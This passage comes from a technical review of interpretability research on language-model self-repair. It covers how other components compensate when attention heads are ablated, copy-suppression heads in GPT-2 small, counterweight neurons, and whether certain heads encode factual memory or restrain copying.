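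"Suppression released" is the weakening of heads that normally lower the answer's logit. When ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the model made up 0.97 logits. Other components supplied 0.51 of this, released suppression supplied 0.32, and normalisation supplied the remaining 0.14 or so. Normalisation never contributed more than 0.21, however many heads were removed, and beyond about 140 heads it made the damage slightly worse. Ahmad and colleagues tested true-or-false judgements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and attribute at most 4.5% of the response they examined to normalisation.

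The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Rushing and Nanda tracked the logit of one token, which rescaling can change a great deal, whereas both later studies tracked a difference between answers. Ahmad and colleagues also moved a neuron's activation closer to its value on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, which doesn't necessarily reduce the residual stream's norm.

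### Neurons that erase less

The Chinchilla study traced much of the compensation to MLP layers that stopped lowering the answer's logit. Rushing and Nanda examined individual neurons in such layers. They illustrate the mechanism with an early component that adds x to a logit and a later one that takes the result as input and subtracts 0.7x. The early component's direct effect is x, but removing it also removes the subtraction, which they call anti-erasure, so the logit falls by only 0.3x.

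They tested for this by ablating head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, which comes just before the model's last MLP layer. On the tokens where that layer repaired the most, they identified the neuron whose contribution rose furthest. This neuron usually lowered the right token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole nearly always raised that logit, so measuring only the whole layer would have missed the erasure.

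A few neurons can account for a large part of the repair. When Rushing and Nanda ablated head 30.8 in Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases they examined. They also report that the top few neurons often accounted for most of the layer's repair, but they don't give an overall figure.

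About 60% of the neurons in the layer changed very little, and the other 40% shifted by small amounts that partly cancelled out. When many neurons move in both directions, the largest increases can add up to more than the layer's total repair. The neuron that moved most on each token will also always show a large response, because it was selected for that, so the sign of its original contribution is better evidence of erasure. In Llama-7B, only the top neuron was clearly an eraser on average.

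The erasing neurons responsible for repair also vary from one text to another. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten largest contributors to repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Disabling a few erasing neurons identified on one set of prompts therefore may not prevent repair on another.

### Less repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues also compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. Removing a fixed number of heads would damage some models more than others, so they chose ablations that removed a direct contribution of roughly 0.8 logits in each. In a separate run, they froze the heads that compensated most for the loss at their outputs from the intact model. A negative number in the table means the margin rose.

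| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Fall in margin | Fall with responding heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

The three smallest models overcorrected, while the two largest made up only about a third of the loss. Yet individual heads did compensate in the largest model. Freezing the responding heads in Pythia-12B increased the damage by 0.30 logits, even though the direct contributions of all remaining heads except the suppressing ones had risen by a net of only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that helpful and harmful changes partly cancel when a response involves many heads. Covering 90% of the positive response took 34 heads in the 12B model, compared with one in the 1B model.

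Pythia-6.9B is close in size to the Chinchilla model but recovered much less than 70%. The two figures are hard to compare because the Chinchilla experiment ablated whole attention layers in factual recall, while the Pythia experiment ablated selected heads in a name task. Still, they differ too much to justify multiplying every ablation result by the same correction factor. To find out how much repair affected a result on conflict prompts, a researcher has to measure it in that model and on those prompts.

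### Why self-repair exists

Resistance to ablation looks like a waste of parameters, because no one ablates a model's heads in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout explained the backup name movers. A network that keeps losing random parts during training would benefit from substitutes. But dropout can't be the general explanation, because the hydra effect also appeared in Chinchilla, which was trained without any form of dropout. Dropout could still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2, which was trained with it.

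Evidence from intact models further complicates the role of dropout. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers write on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the model tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues did not find this pattern in GPT-2 or Phi, and suggest that dropout may be the reason. If so, dropout is associated with less correction between neighbouring layers. But GPT-2 still shows plenty of self-repair, so self-repair does not depend on this kind of correction.

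Where the correction does occur, it can turn into compensation. Patrawala and colleagues varied how much of one layer's contribution the next layer received. Doubling the contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and reducing it weakened the opposition roughly in proportion. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often wrote in the direction of the missing output, especially early in the model. They caution that such an extreme change may trigger a separate mechanism. The correction develops during training. It was absent from OLMo 7B after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%.

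McGrath and colleagues proposed that training might damage components by accident. If a weight update occasionally broke a layer, a model with substitutes for that layer would lose less performance, much as it would under deliberate dropout. They call this "natural dropout" and describe it as conjecture. It requires such accidents to be frequent enough for the benefits of substitutes to outweigh their drawbacks, and the paper offers no evidence that this is the case.

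In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers without MLP layers to continue number sequences, using only uncorrupted examples. When they corrupted 40% of the input, the larger model still predicted the next number correctly half the time. A model can therefore be robust to a kind of damage it wasn't trained on, which may make it less surprising that models withstand ablations that weren't part of their training.

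The parallel is limited because the redundancy in a corrupted sequence is in the input, whereas self-repair after an ablation depends on redundancy among the model's components. When a sequence such as 2, 4, 6, 8 is corrupted, the model can infer the rule from the many numbers that remain clean. Garg and Beck call the two problems "related but distinct". They found that disabling up to all eight heads in a single layer left accuracy close to normal, but they averaged this result over layers and did not measure whether other heads changed, so the disabled heads may have been unnecessary.

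Rushing and Nanda favour a different account, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. It holds that the residual stream carries an estimate of the next token, which many layers update, each reducing the remaining error. Several heads may be able to do the same job, such as copying a name. The first head to do it also adds a signal to the stream that the job is done, which causes later heads to do less. If an experimenter removes the first head, that signal is missing and a later head does the job instead. Self-repair would then be a by-product of how the model normally works.

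Some heads respond to their own output as this account requires. Rushing and Nanda added the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium back into the stream that the head reads. The head's direct effect fell further as they added more of the output. Other heads responded in the opposite way and wrote more. The backup name movers also copy names in some ordinary texts without any ablation, which suggests that they do more than compensate for ablated heads.

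In another test, Rushing and Nanda gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began to copy names. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the procedure amounts to zeroing every component in between, including the name movers, and so partly repeats the original ablation.

They also list evidence against the hypothesis. Other components did not appear to compensate for the loss of previous-token heads or induction heads, though this was an informal observation. Circuits in which one head depends on the specific output of another, such as the S-inhibition heads in the name task, do not fit the idea of interchangeable layers refining a guess. The hypothesis probably covers only some tasks. Where it holds, a later head's contribution depends on what earlier components have already written, so researchers could not treat recall and copying as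 independent processes whose strengths add up.

Some self-repair may have no function. An ablation can put a model into a state that no text would produce, and training does little to shape how the model behaves there. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models repaired themselves intentionally, but changed their view when they found that normalisation alone could produce the effect. They suspect that other cases are also side effects of unnatural activations.

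Several findings limit this explanation. The backups in GPT-2 small respond much more to the loss of the name movers than to equally damaging ablations of other heads, which a general disturbance would not explain. Erasure happens in the intact model, and ablation only weakens it. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that copy suppression heads behave in much the same way in the name task.

Compensation also occurs when heads are damaged but still running. Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M at very low precision, using deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the margin fell by only 0.54.

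## Suppression that is released when its target is removed

In the name task, heads 10.7 and 11.10 of GPT-2 small normally lower the right name's logit, and they lower it less once the name movers are gone. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traces this to something head 10.7 does on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components of the model predict "love", a word the prompt already contains. Head 10.7 lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war". The process has three steps:

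1. Prior copying: earlier components raise the logit of a token that already appears in the prompt.
2. Attention: head 10.7 attends from the current position back to that token.
3. Suppression: the head writes an output that lowers the same token's logit.

The researchers sampled cases from the 5% of completions on which the head had the largest effect, and 80% of those cases met all three conditions. In one, the text reads "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess passwords", and the head makes the model less likely to predict a premature second "Adobe".

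They then checked steps 2 and 3 in the head's weights, without running the model on any text. One set of weights determines what the head writes when it attends to a token. For 84.70% of tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token makes it one of the ten whose logits the head lowers most. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the". Another set of weights determines where the head attends. The researchers gave the head a query containing only the prediction of one token and compared how much it attended to each token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the predicted token received the most attention.

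To find out how much of the head's behaviour this covers, they deleted everything else it does. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from that output kept only the part that lowers the token's own logit. The score compares how far this moves the model's output probabilities with how far they move when the head's direct effect is ablated:

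share explained = 1 − (shift with only copy suppression kept ÷ shift with the head's direct effect ablated) = 76.9%.

The share is 82% when measured by the head's average effect on prediction error, but only 45% when measured by the size of the change on individual tokens. The researchers also do not explain exactly when the head suppresses or how strongly.

Copy suppression lowers GPT-2 small's error on average, although head 10.7 worsens the prediction on almost as many completions as it improves. Removing the head's direct effect changes the model from overconfident to underconfident. This fits Wang and colleagues' guess that such heads hedge against confident mistakes, but the researchers consider every explanation of why the head develops speculative.

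### Why removing a copier releases its suppressor

Step 2 depends on step 1. If nothing upstream predicts "love", nothing directs head 10.7 to attend to it, and the suppression stops. In the name task, the name movers supply the prediction. The researchers replaced the output that the two suppressing heads receive from the name movers with output from sentences containing unrelated names. Head 10.7's attention to Mary then exceeded its attention to John by only 0.08, and head 11.10's by only 0.0006, so the heads no longer suppressed Mary more than John.

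To measure how much this matters for self-repair, the researchers ablated the name movers and recorded each later component's direct contribution to the margin before (x) and after (y). A component's share of the repair is

(y − x) ÷ the sum of (y − x) over all later components.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together account for 39% of the net change in later components' contributions, which excludes anything the final normalisation adds.

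Much of the rest comes from backup heads, which respond in the opposite way. The researchers used the weights to work out how the name movers' output changes what later heads attend to.

| Heads | Attention to Mary when the name movers copy her | Effect of attending to Mary |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing heads | More | Lowers her logit |
| Backup heads | Less | Raises her logit |

Removing the name movers reverses both entries in the middle column, and both changes increase the margin. The two kinds of head also seem to respond to different signals. The name movers' output includes a direction that raises Mary's logit. When the researchers removed that direction, most backup heads behaved much as before, so they must be responding to something else in the output. The suppressing heads respond to that direction, but it explains only part of their attention.

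Suppressors can also compensate for each other. Once head 10.7 has lowered a token's logit, head 11.10 has less to suppress, and ablating 10.7 often makes 11.10 suppress more. Ablating one suppressor to measure how strongly the model suppresses an answer may therefore give an underestimate, just as ablating one name mover underestimates the support for an answer.

There is less evidence for other models. The same weight test identified two of the three heads in GPT-2 medium that most lower the score of the right name. The researchers also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout.

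### A slope in place of a switch

Ahmad and colleagues extend this idea from a few heads to self-repair in general. They argue that later components oppose an earlier signal all the time, and that ablation only removes what they were opposing. Self-repair would then have a single mechanism, which Rushing and Nanda had concluded was unlikely. A single ablation cannot test this explanation because it shows only the states before and after, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in steps.

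Their main task asks a model whether a statement is true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differs only in the fact asserted. The margin is the average logit of the tokens for the correct verdict minus the average logit of the tokens for the wrong one. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, using 478 to 598 pairs per model, all of which that model judged correctly. In every model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the margin.

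To set the strength of the core's signal, they compare a core neuron's activation on a prompt, a(x), with its activation on the partner prompt, a(x′):

m = (a(x) + a(x′)) / 2 and Δ = a(x′) − a(x).

A dose λ sets the neuron's activation to m − λΔ/2. At λ = +1 the neuron keeps its normal value. At λ = 0 its value is halfway between those on the two prompts, so it no longer distinguishes true from false. At λ = −1 it takes its value from the partner prompt.

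Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so that m = 4 and Δ = −4. Setting the neuron to any value v then gives a dose of 2(m − v)/Δ, or (v − 4)/2. Zero ablation is a dose of −2, which pushes towards "false" twice as hard as the false statement itself would, rather than only removing the evidence that the statement is true. Replacing the activation with an average of 4 gives a dose of 0. Resampling gives +1 if the other prompt is true and −1 if it is false, so it either changes nothing or inverts the signal. This variation in dose may explain some of the scatter in ablation results. Even mean ablation reached a dose of 5.1 in absolute value on some of Ahmad and colleagues' pairs.

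At each dose, they measure what a later component contributes. They replace its activation with the one it has on the partner prompt, with the core at the same dose there, and record how far the margin falls. A positive contribution E supports the correct verdict and a negative one opposes it. Because the components after it are free to respond, E is a total effect, whereas the 39% in the name task comes from direct effects. They propose that E follows a straight line:

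E = own + γ × λ.

Here "own" is the contribution that remains when the core no longer distinguishes true from false, and γ (gamma) is the component's response to the core. If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight, and its contribution rises as the core's signal is removed. If γ is positive, the component is a relay and passes the signal on.

The table gives the fitted contribution, in logits, of one counterweight neuron in each model.

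| Model | Core intact (λ = +1) | Signal removed (λ = 0) | Signal inverted (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.047 | −0.015 | +0.017 |
| Gemma | −0.848 | −0.195 | +0.458 |
| Qwen | −2.952 | −1.790 | −0.628 |
| Mistral | −0.791 | −0.393 | +0.005 |

All four neurons push the intact model away from the correct verdict, and they do so less when the signal is removed, so they all count as compensating under the usual before-and-after test.

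Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 directions that come after the core. A direction is either a single neuron or a fixed pattern in what an attention head or MLP layer writes. For 68 of them, γ differed reliably from zero; 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The test did not take into account how well a straight line fitted the responses, so the 68 directions respond to the core but do not necessarily do so linearly.

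The counterweights also differ greatly in strength between models. In Llama, inverting the core lowers the average margin by about 2 logits, while the contributions of all 18 counterweights rise by only about 0.2 in total. In Qwen, the margin falls by about 5 logits, and the contribution of the single neuron in the table rises by 2.3. Counterweights may therefore account for much of the compensation in one model and very little in another.

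### How well the line holds

Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +½ and −½. Depending on the model, the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at the new doses. However, joining the neighbouring measured points reduced the squared error to about a quarter of the straight line's, and a quadratic curve reduced it to about a sixth. The result supports a smooth, roughly linear response, as they acknowledge, but does not favour a straight line over other smooth curves. Beyond −1 the response usually flattens, so they limit the claim to doses between −1 and +1.

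Each measured point is also an average over hundreds of pairs, so the average could rise smoothly even if a component switched on abruptly at a different dose for each pair. Ruling this out would require looking at the responses on individual prompts.

The slope is partly predictable from the model's weights. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the direction in which the core writes matches the direction that each later component reads. Components with a closer match tended to have larger slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. The match doesn't predict the slope's sign or exact size. It also predicts a component's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope, so it reflects how strongly two components are connected more than compensation in particular.

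These results come from one true-or-false question, measured at a single token. Ahmad and colleagues also chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "lie" and "wrong", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence about components in general.

The name task in GPT-2 small is a useful check because other researchers had already chosen the heads in its circuit. Ahmad and colleagues took name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and swapped the two names to set the dose. Ten heads of the circuit lie in later layers, where the core can affect them. Seven of these responded linearly to the dose, and all seven were counterweights to the core.

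| Head | γ | Follows the line |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.6 | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.10 | −0.035 | No |
| 11.9 | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.6 | −0.012 | No |
| 10.1 | −0.004 | No |

Head 10.7 has a slope seven times the next largest, as expected of a head that suppresses whatever the name movers copy. Head 10.0 is a name mover. Ahmad and colleagues classify the other five as backups, although head 11.6 is not on Wang and colleagues' list.

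Head 11.10 had a curved response because it reads the core largely through 10.7. When Ahmad and colleagues held 10.7 at its swapped value, the response of 11.10 became nearly straight and its slope steepened from −0.07 to −0.27. These two values come from a slightly different fit than the one in the table.

The slopes of heads 10.1 and 10.6 were too small to distinguish from zero. Yet 10.6 was one of the clearer backups when Gong and colleagues zeroed all three name movers. Two differences between the interventions might explain this. Ahmad and colleagues left name mover 10.0 free to respond, and their dose of 0 removes only the difference between the two names, so the core still writes whatever is common to copying either name. A backup that responds to whether any name has been copied, and not to which one, could therefore not respond to the change.

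### Dormant backups or standing opposition

The equation shows why a before-and-after comparison cannot decide between the two accounts. Removing the signal takes λ from +1 to 0, so the component's contribution changes by

E(0) − E(+1) = own − (own + γ) = −γ.

If γ is negative, this is an increase. Every counterweight therefore appears to compensate when its partner is removed, as does a backup that was inactive until then.

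The sign of γ also does not determine whether a component opposes the answer in the intact model, where its contribution is own + γ. One direction in Mistral is a counterweight with a γ of −0.083, but its own value is +0.302, so it supports the correct verdict by about 0.22 logits while the core is intact.

Three invented components each gain 0.3 when the signal is removed. The first has own value 0 and γ = −0.3, and the second has own value 0.3 and the same γ. The third contributes nothing until λ falls below ¼, and then contributes 0.3.

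| Component | Signal doubled (λ = +2) | Intact (λ = +1) | Signal halved (λ = +½) | Signal removed (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes the answer | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Silent but balanced | −0.3 | 0 | +0.15 | +0.3 |
| Dormant until needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.3 |

The first component can be identified from the intact model alone, because it already writes against the answer. The second and third look identical to each other before and after an ordinary ablation, so telling them apart requires partially reducing the signal or increasing it.

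Head 10.7 clearly resembles the first component. When *Copy Suppression* added larger and larger copies of name mover 9.9's output to its input, the head attended more and more to the right name. The backups in GPT-2 small are harder to classify. Gong and colleagues found that, as a group, they already supported the right name in the intact model, so they were neither inactive nor working against the answer. Their importance also grew gradually.

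"Standing opposition" is a misleading description of these heads. The weights suggest that the name movers suppress the backups by drawing the backups' attention away from Mary, rather than that the backups write against Mary. Ahmad and colleagues are probably right that the connection exists before the ablation. But a head that supports an answer less than it could is different from a head that lowers the answer's logit, even if both have a negative γ.

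They also concede that their results do not rule out a truly dormant backup, a head that barely responds to the core in the intact model and becomes active only after the ablation. Such a head would be evidence against their account. To be convincing, this behavior would have to appear on individual prompts and under small changes in the signal, since the average could hide a switch.

### Cutting only the direct path

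Gupta and colleagues looked for the source of the signal that triggers each response. In six Pythia models, they first ablated the heads that retrieve the right name, which changes the input of everything downstream. They then ran a narrower test, a path cut, that removed those heads' output only from the input of selected later heads.

The suppressing heads suppressed less after the path cut. The backup heads contributed more to the right name after the full ablation, but about the same or slightly less after the path cut. Suppressors therefore seem to read the retrieved name directly from the heads that wrote it, while backups respond to a wider change that reaches them at least partly through other components.

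This is good evidence for two mechanisms, but it doesn't show that backups are dormant. An effect with a fixed slope can also pass through an intermediate component, as it does from the name movers through 10.7 to 11.10. The result does limit how much compensation one could predict by matching the weights of two components, since that method detects only direct connections. It also seems to conflict with the weight analysis of GPT-2 small, where the name movers appear to influence the backups directly. Both findings could be correct, because the models and heads differ and Gupta and colleagues report averages over the selected heads.

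### Opposition in intact models

If compensation often comes from released suppression, intact models should contain a lot of suppression. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) measured how much individual neurons and attention channels contributed to the predicted token's logit in 18 models. The negative contributions added up to a median of seven times the net contribution, so components typically added eight logits and subtracted seven for every logit of net support.

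Oskin argues that this opposing mass is mostly a by-product of carrying information between layers and keeping the residual stream organised, and "is not a rival circuit the net hides". A model of GPT-2 small's size still produced the same token with all but eight components at the predicting position zeroed. However, Oskin's count comes from intact runs, so it does not show which opposing components would weaken if their target were removed.

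Patrawala and colleagues supply some of that missing evidence for whole layers. They found that neighbouring layers oppose each other, and that this opposition grew and shrank with the earlier layer's output. They suggested that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes those that do not fit the context. They did not test this, though their analysis of how a layer responds to small changes in its input indicated that it reverses changes in some directions and reinforces them in others.

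Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, tested it and found a less purposeful explanation. Most recent models use gated MLP layers, in which a neuron's output is

gate value × what the neuron reads × a fixed write direction.

The usual gate functions, SiLU and GELU, dip slightly below zero when the gate is closed, to a minimum of about −0.28 for SiLU. A neuron with a closed gate therefore still passes on a small negative multiple of what it reads. If it writes in the same direction as it reads, it partly cancels its own input, whatever that input represents.

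Dam and Gopalakrishnan replaced one layer's output with a random direction of the same size and measured how strongly the next layer's output opposed it. In the six models with the clearest opposition between layers, this general damping accounted for 55% to 70% of the opposition. Extra damping of the kinds of output the earlier layer tends to produce accounted for another 26% to 41%. At most 12% was specific to the earlier layer's actual output on that token.

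In three models with weak opposition, the split gave less support to their claim that most of the opposition is unspecific. Damping at the random rate would keep only 40% to 50% of the effect in these models, which met a condition they had set in advance for refuting the claim. Even there, the next layer damped typical outputs of the earlier layer more than the actual one, which is hard to reconcile with selective rejection. In two tests, setting the negative values of closed gates to zero in a single MLP layer removed nearly all of the opposition, which also supports the explanation.

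All four models in Ahmad and colleagues' true-or-false task have gated MLP layers, and 35 of the 52 counterweights are MLP neurons. Some of those neurons may weaken signals in general, not just those related to truth. This cannot explain head 10.7, because it is an attention head and GPT-2 small has no gated MLP layers. A component that lowers an answer's logit may therefore be suppressing a copied token, as 10.7 does, or weakening almost anything it receives, and neither requires a second process that favours a different answer.

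### Less suppression to release in larger models

Gupta and colleagues found that larger models have less standing suppression in the name task. In Pythia-410M, the suppressing heads lower the margin by about 1.1 logits, or 25% of its final value. In Pythia-12B, they lower it by 0.2 logits, or 5%. A larger model therefore has less suppression to release when the retrieval heads fail.

Repair does not decline steadily, and the release of suppression does not always account for most of the repair. The table breaks down the response to the ablations that removed roughly 0.8 logits from each model. The last column shows how far the margin fell when Gupta and colleagues froze both the suppressing heads and the main responding heads at their outputs from the intact model.

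| Pythia model | Suppression released | Net change in other heads | Fall with both frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| 1B | −0.05 | 1.11 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.17 | 0.09 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.08 | 0.07 | 1.02 |

The release of suppression accounts for most of the self-repair in the 410M model and none of it in the 1B and 1.4B models, where other heads make up the loss. Both responses are small in models of 2.8B parameters or more.

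In the 1B model, freezing the one main backup head still left the margin slightly above its original value. Freezing the suppressing heads too made the margin fall by 0.82, even though those heads had released no suppression in the ordinary ablation. The two responses may substitute for each other. The backup head normally restores the name, which gives the suppressing heads something to suppress, so they may release their suppression only when the backup head is frozen. If so, the share of repair attributed to each mechanism depends on which other components are free to respond, and the 39% in GPT-2 small may not hold under a different intervention.

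Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models suppress more because they overshoot. They applied the logit lens after each layer and found that, in the four smaller models, the right name's margin over the wrong name rose above its final value before falling. In the 6.9B and 12B models, the margin peaked at the last layer. During training, suppression tended to grow along with the overshoot, which fits the idea that suppression develops to correct it. But the overshoot disappeared when they compared the right name with the average of all other tokens, so it depends on the measure. They also fixed the number of suppressing heads at two in every model. Larger models have many more heads, and if suppression is spread more thinly among them, counting only two would make it seem to shrink as models grow.

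## The heads said to carry factual memory

Ortu and colleagues traced the competition between recall and copying to individual attention heads. In GPT-2 small, the two heads they found to favor the factual token are 10.7 and 11.10, which also suppress copying in the name task. GPT-2 small gave the counterfactual token on 96% of its Redefine prompts. They also tested Pythia-6.9B on a separate set of 10,000 prompts, where it gave the factual token on about 30%, more often than GPT-2 small did on its own set.

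They first applied the logit lens at every layer and position. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the factual token scored highest at the position of the subject ("iPhone"), and the counterfactual token scored highest where the prompt states it. In later layers, both tokens appeared at the last position, where each logit grew from below 1 to around 15. The counterfactual token had the higher logit there after the fifth layer, and attention layers widened the gap more than MLP layers did.

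To find the heads responsible, they gave each one a score:

Δ = contribution to the counterfactual token's logit − contribution to the factual token's logit.

A few heads had large positive scores, notably 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 and 10.10. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 had large negative scores and accounted for 33% and 37%, respectively, of all the negative contributions in the model.

Two interventions confirmed that heads 10.7 and 11.10 affect the answer. Ablating both heads cut the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Ortu and colleagues then multiplied each head's attention from the last position to the stated answer. They tried factors of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A factor of 5 worked best, raising the share of factual answers to about 50%. Applying the same factor to heads 17.28, 20.18 and 21.8 of Pythia-6.9B also brought that model's share to about 50%. In GPT-2 small, the intervention changes only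 two of 33,264 attention values. Ortu and colleagues describe it as strengthening the factual recall mechanism.

### What the two heads write

A negative Δ does not show that a head recalls anything. A head scores −1.1 whether it adds 1.1 to Apple's logit or subtracts 1.1 from Google's, but it supplies the answer only if it raises Apple's logit.

Ortu and colleagues found that the two heads lower Google's logit. Both attend mainly to the stated answer, as do the heads that copy it. The two heads' average contributions to the counterfactual token's logit are −1.13 and −1.05, the lowest in the model. They also contribute less to the factual token's logit than the average head in their layers.

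This is enough to change the answer. Suppose Apple's logit is 14.8 and Google's is 14.5, and the two heads together lower Google's logit by 2.2. Removing the heads raises Google's logit to 16.7, so the model switches from the trained answer, Apple, to the prompt's answer, Google. Apple's logit is still 14.8, so the ablation has removed none of the support for the fact.

Ortu and colleagues call this finding surprising and suggest that lowering the stated answer may be easier for a model to learn than raising the trained one. They also note that *Copy Suppression* had already described both heads as suppressors of copying, but they still attribute the two heads to the factual mechanism. That attribution is harder to defend when their list of heads is compared with the circuit Wang and colleagues mapped in the same model.

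| Head | On Redefine prompts | In the name task |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | Favours the stated answer | Name mover |
| 9.9 | Favours the stated answer | Name mover |
| 10.0 | Favours the stated answer | Name mover |
| 10.10 | Favours the stated answer | Backup name mover |
| 10.7 | Opposes the stated answer | Negative name mover |
| 11.10 | Opposes the stated answer | Negative name mover |

The heads that copy "Mary" also copy "Google", and the heads that lower the logit of "Mary" also lower that of "Google". Some overlap is expected, because both studies looked for heads that write directly to the output, and in GPT-2 small those are mostly in the last few layers. But the heads also push the logit in the same direction in both tasks, and the name task has no answer learned in training to recall.

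Head 10.10 also shows that the label "backup" depends on the task. On Redefine prompts, it is one of the main heads supporting the stated answer even when nothing is ablated.

*Copy Suppression* includes a test in which factual memory could help even less. The researchers gave models a sequence of random tokens and then repeated it, so the models could predict the next token only by copying it from the first sequence. Head 10.7 suppressed the repeated token more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 small, and it also ranked highest for copy suppression in the name task. The researchers concluded that a component can appear to follow a task-specific algorithm when it is following a more general pattern.

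### A memory process or feedback on copying

The two interpretations differ in what they say the suppression depends on. Write *a* for the support that recall gives the factual token, *c* for the support that copying gives the counterfactual token, and *s* for the amount by which heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the counterfactual token. Leaving everything else aside,

lead of the factual token = a − c + s.

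*s* should rise and fall with *a* if the heads belong to a memory process, and with *c* if they are feedback on copying. For instance, if s = 0.2c, the heads subtract 2 from Google's logit when copying adds 10, and 1 when copying adds 5, whether or not the model knows who developed the iPhone. In that case, ablating the heads and recording the change measures how strongly the model was copying.

The evidence from other tasks favours feedback. With random tokens there is no fact to recall, so *a* is zero, yet head 10.7 still suppresses. In the name task, Ahmad and colleagues found that the head's opposition weakened steadily as they reduced the name movers' signal.

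If the same holds on conflict prompts, ablation cannot cleanly separate the copying heads from the supposed memory heads. Removing heads 9.6 and 9.9 would weaken the copying of Google, which would also weaken the suppression. The supposed memory heads would then seem weaker too, and the ablation would understate how much the copying heads contribute.

### When the prompt states the truth

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether heads suppress copying in general or only statements that contradict what the model has learned. It replaces the false statement in each prompt with the true one, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Strengthening the heads should make "Apple" less likely if they suppress copying in general, but should do little harm if they suppress only contradictions.

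When Campregher and colleagues increased the attention from heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small to the stated answer, the share of correct answers fell steadily, to below 90% at a factor of 5 and below 70% at a factor of 10. When they strengthened the three corresponding heads in Pythia-6.9B, the share was also below 70% at a factor of 10. Most of Pythia's wrong answers were "the" or "also", so the change had lowered the leading candidate without raising another fact in its place.

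A tenfold increase in attention is artificial and could damage the model's output in general. Campregher and colleagues partly addressed this by strengthening random heads in the same layers of GPT-2 small on the original prompts. The model still mostly gave the counterfactual token when they strengthened these heads by up to a factor of 10. Strengthening an arbitrary late head is therefore unlikely to cause the same fall in correct answers, although they did not run this control on the prompts that state the truth.

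They also varied the attention factor on the original prompts. Setting it to zero, so that the two heads did not attend to the stated answer but could still attend elsewhere, left 65 factual answers out of 10,000. Ortu and colleagues report the same 0.65% for ablating the heads. Either the two interventions were identical, or nearly all of the heads' influence on the answer comes from attending to the stated answer. A head that retrieved the fact from the subject would have kept some of its influence with the factor at zero.

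Attention heads may not be the only components that restrain copying. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) studied entropy neurons, which mainly change how evenly the model spreads probability over tokens and have little effect on their ranking. They replaced the activations of 12 such neurons in the last MLP layer of Phi-1.5 with their averages. Of the answers that had matched neither memory nor the prompt, 2.5% switched to the prompt's answer, compared with 0.3% when they did the same to random neurons. Only 0.4% of the memorised answers switched, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. These results are consistent with entropy neurons restraining copying, but the neurons account for very little of what looks like memory.

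### Factual answers that the model could have copied

Copying may explain some of the factual answers too. Campregher and colleagues found that in 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contains the correct answer. With the attention of the two heads multiplied by 10, GPT-2 small gave the factual token on 71% of these prompts. On the rest, it gave the factual token only 23% of the time, and 45% of its answers were neither the factual nor the counterfactual token.

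By these figures, about five in six of the factual answers came from prompts that already contained the answer. The intervention strengthens suppression only at the position of the false statement, so the model can still copy the right answer from the subject.

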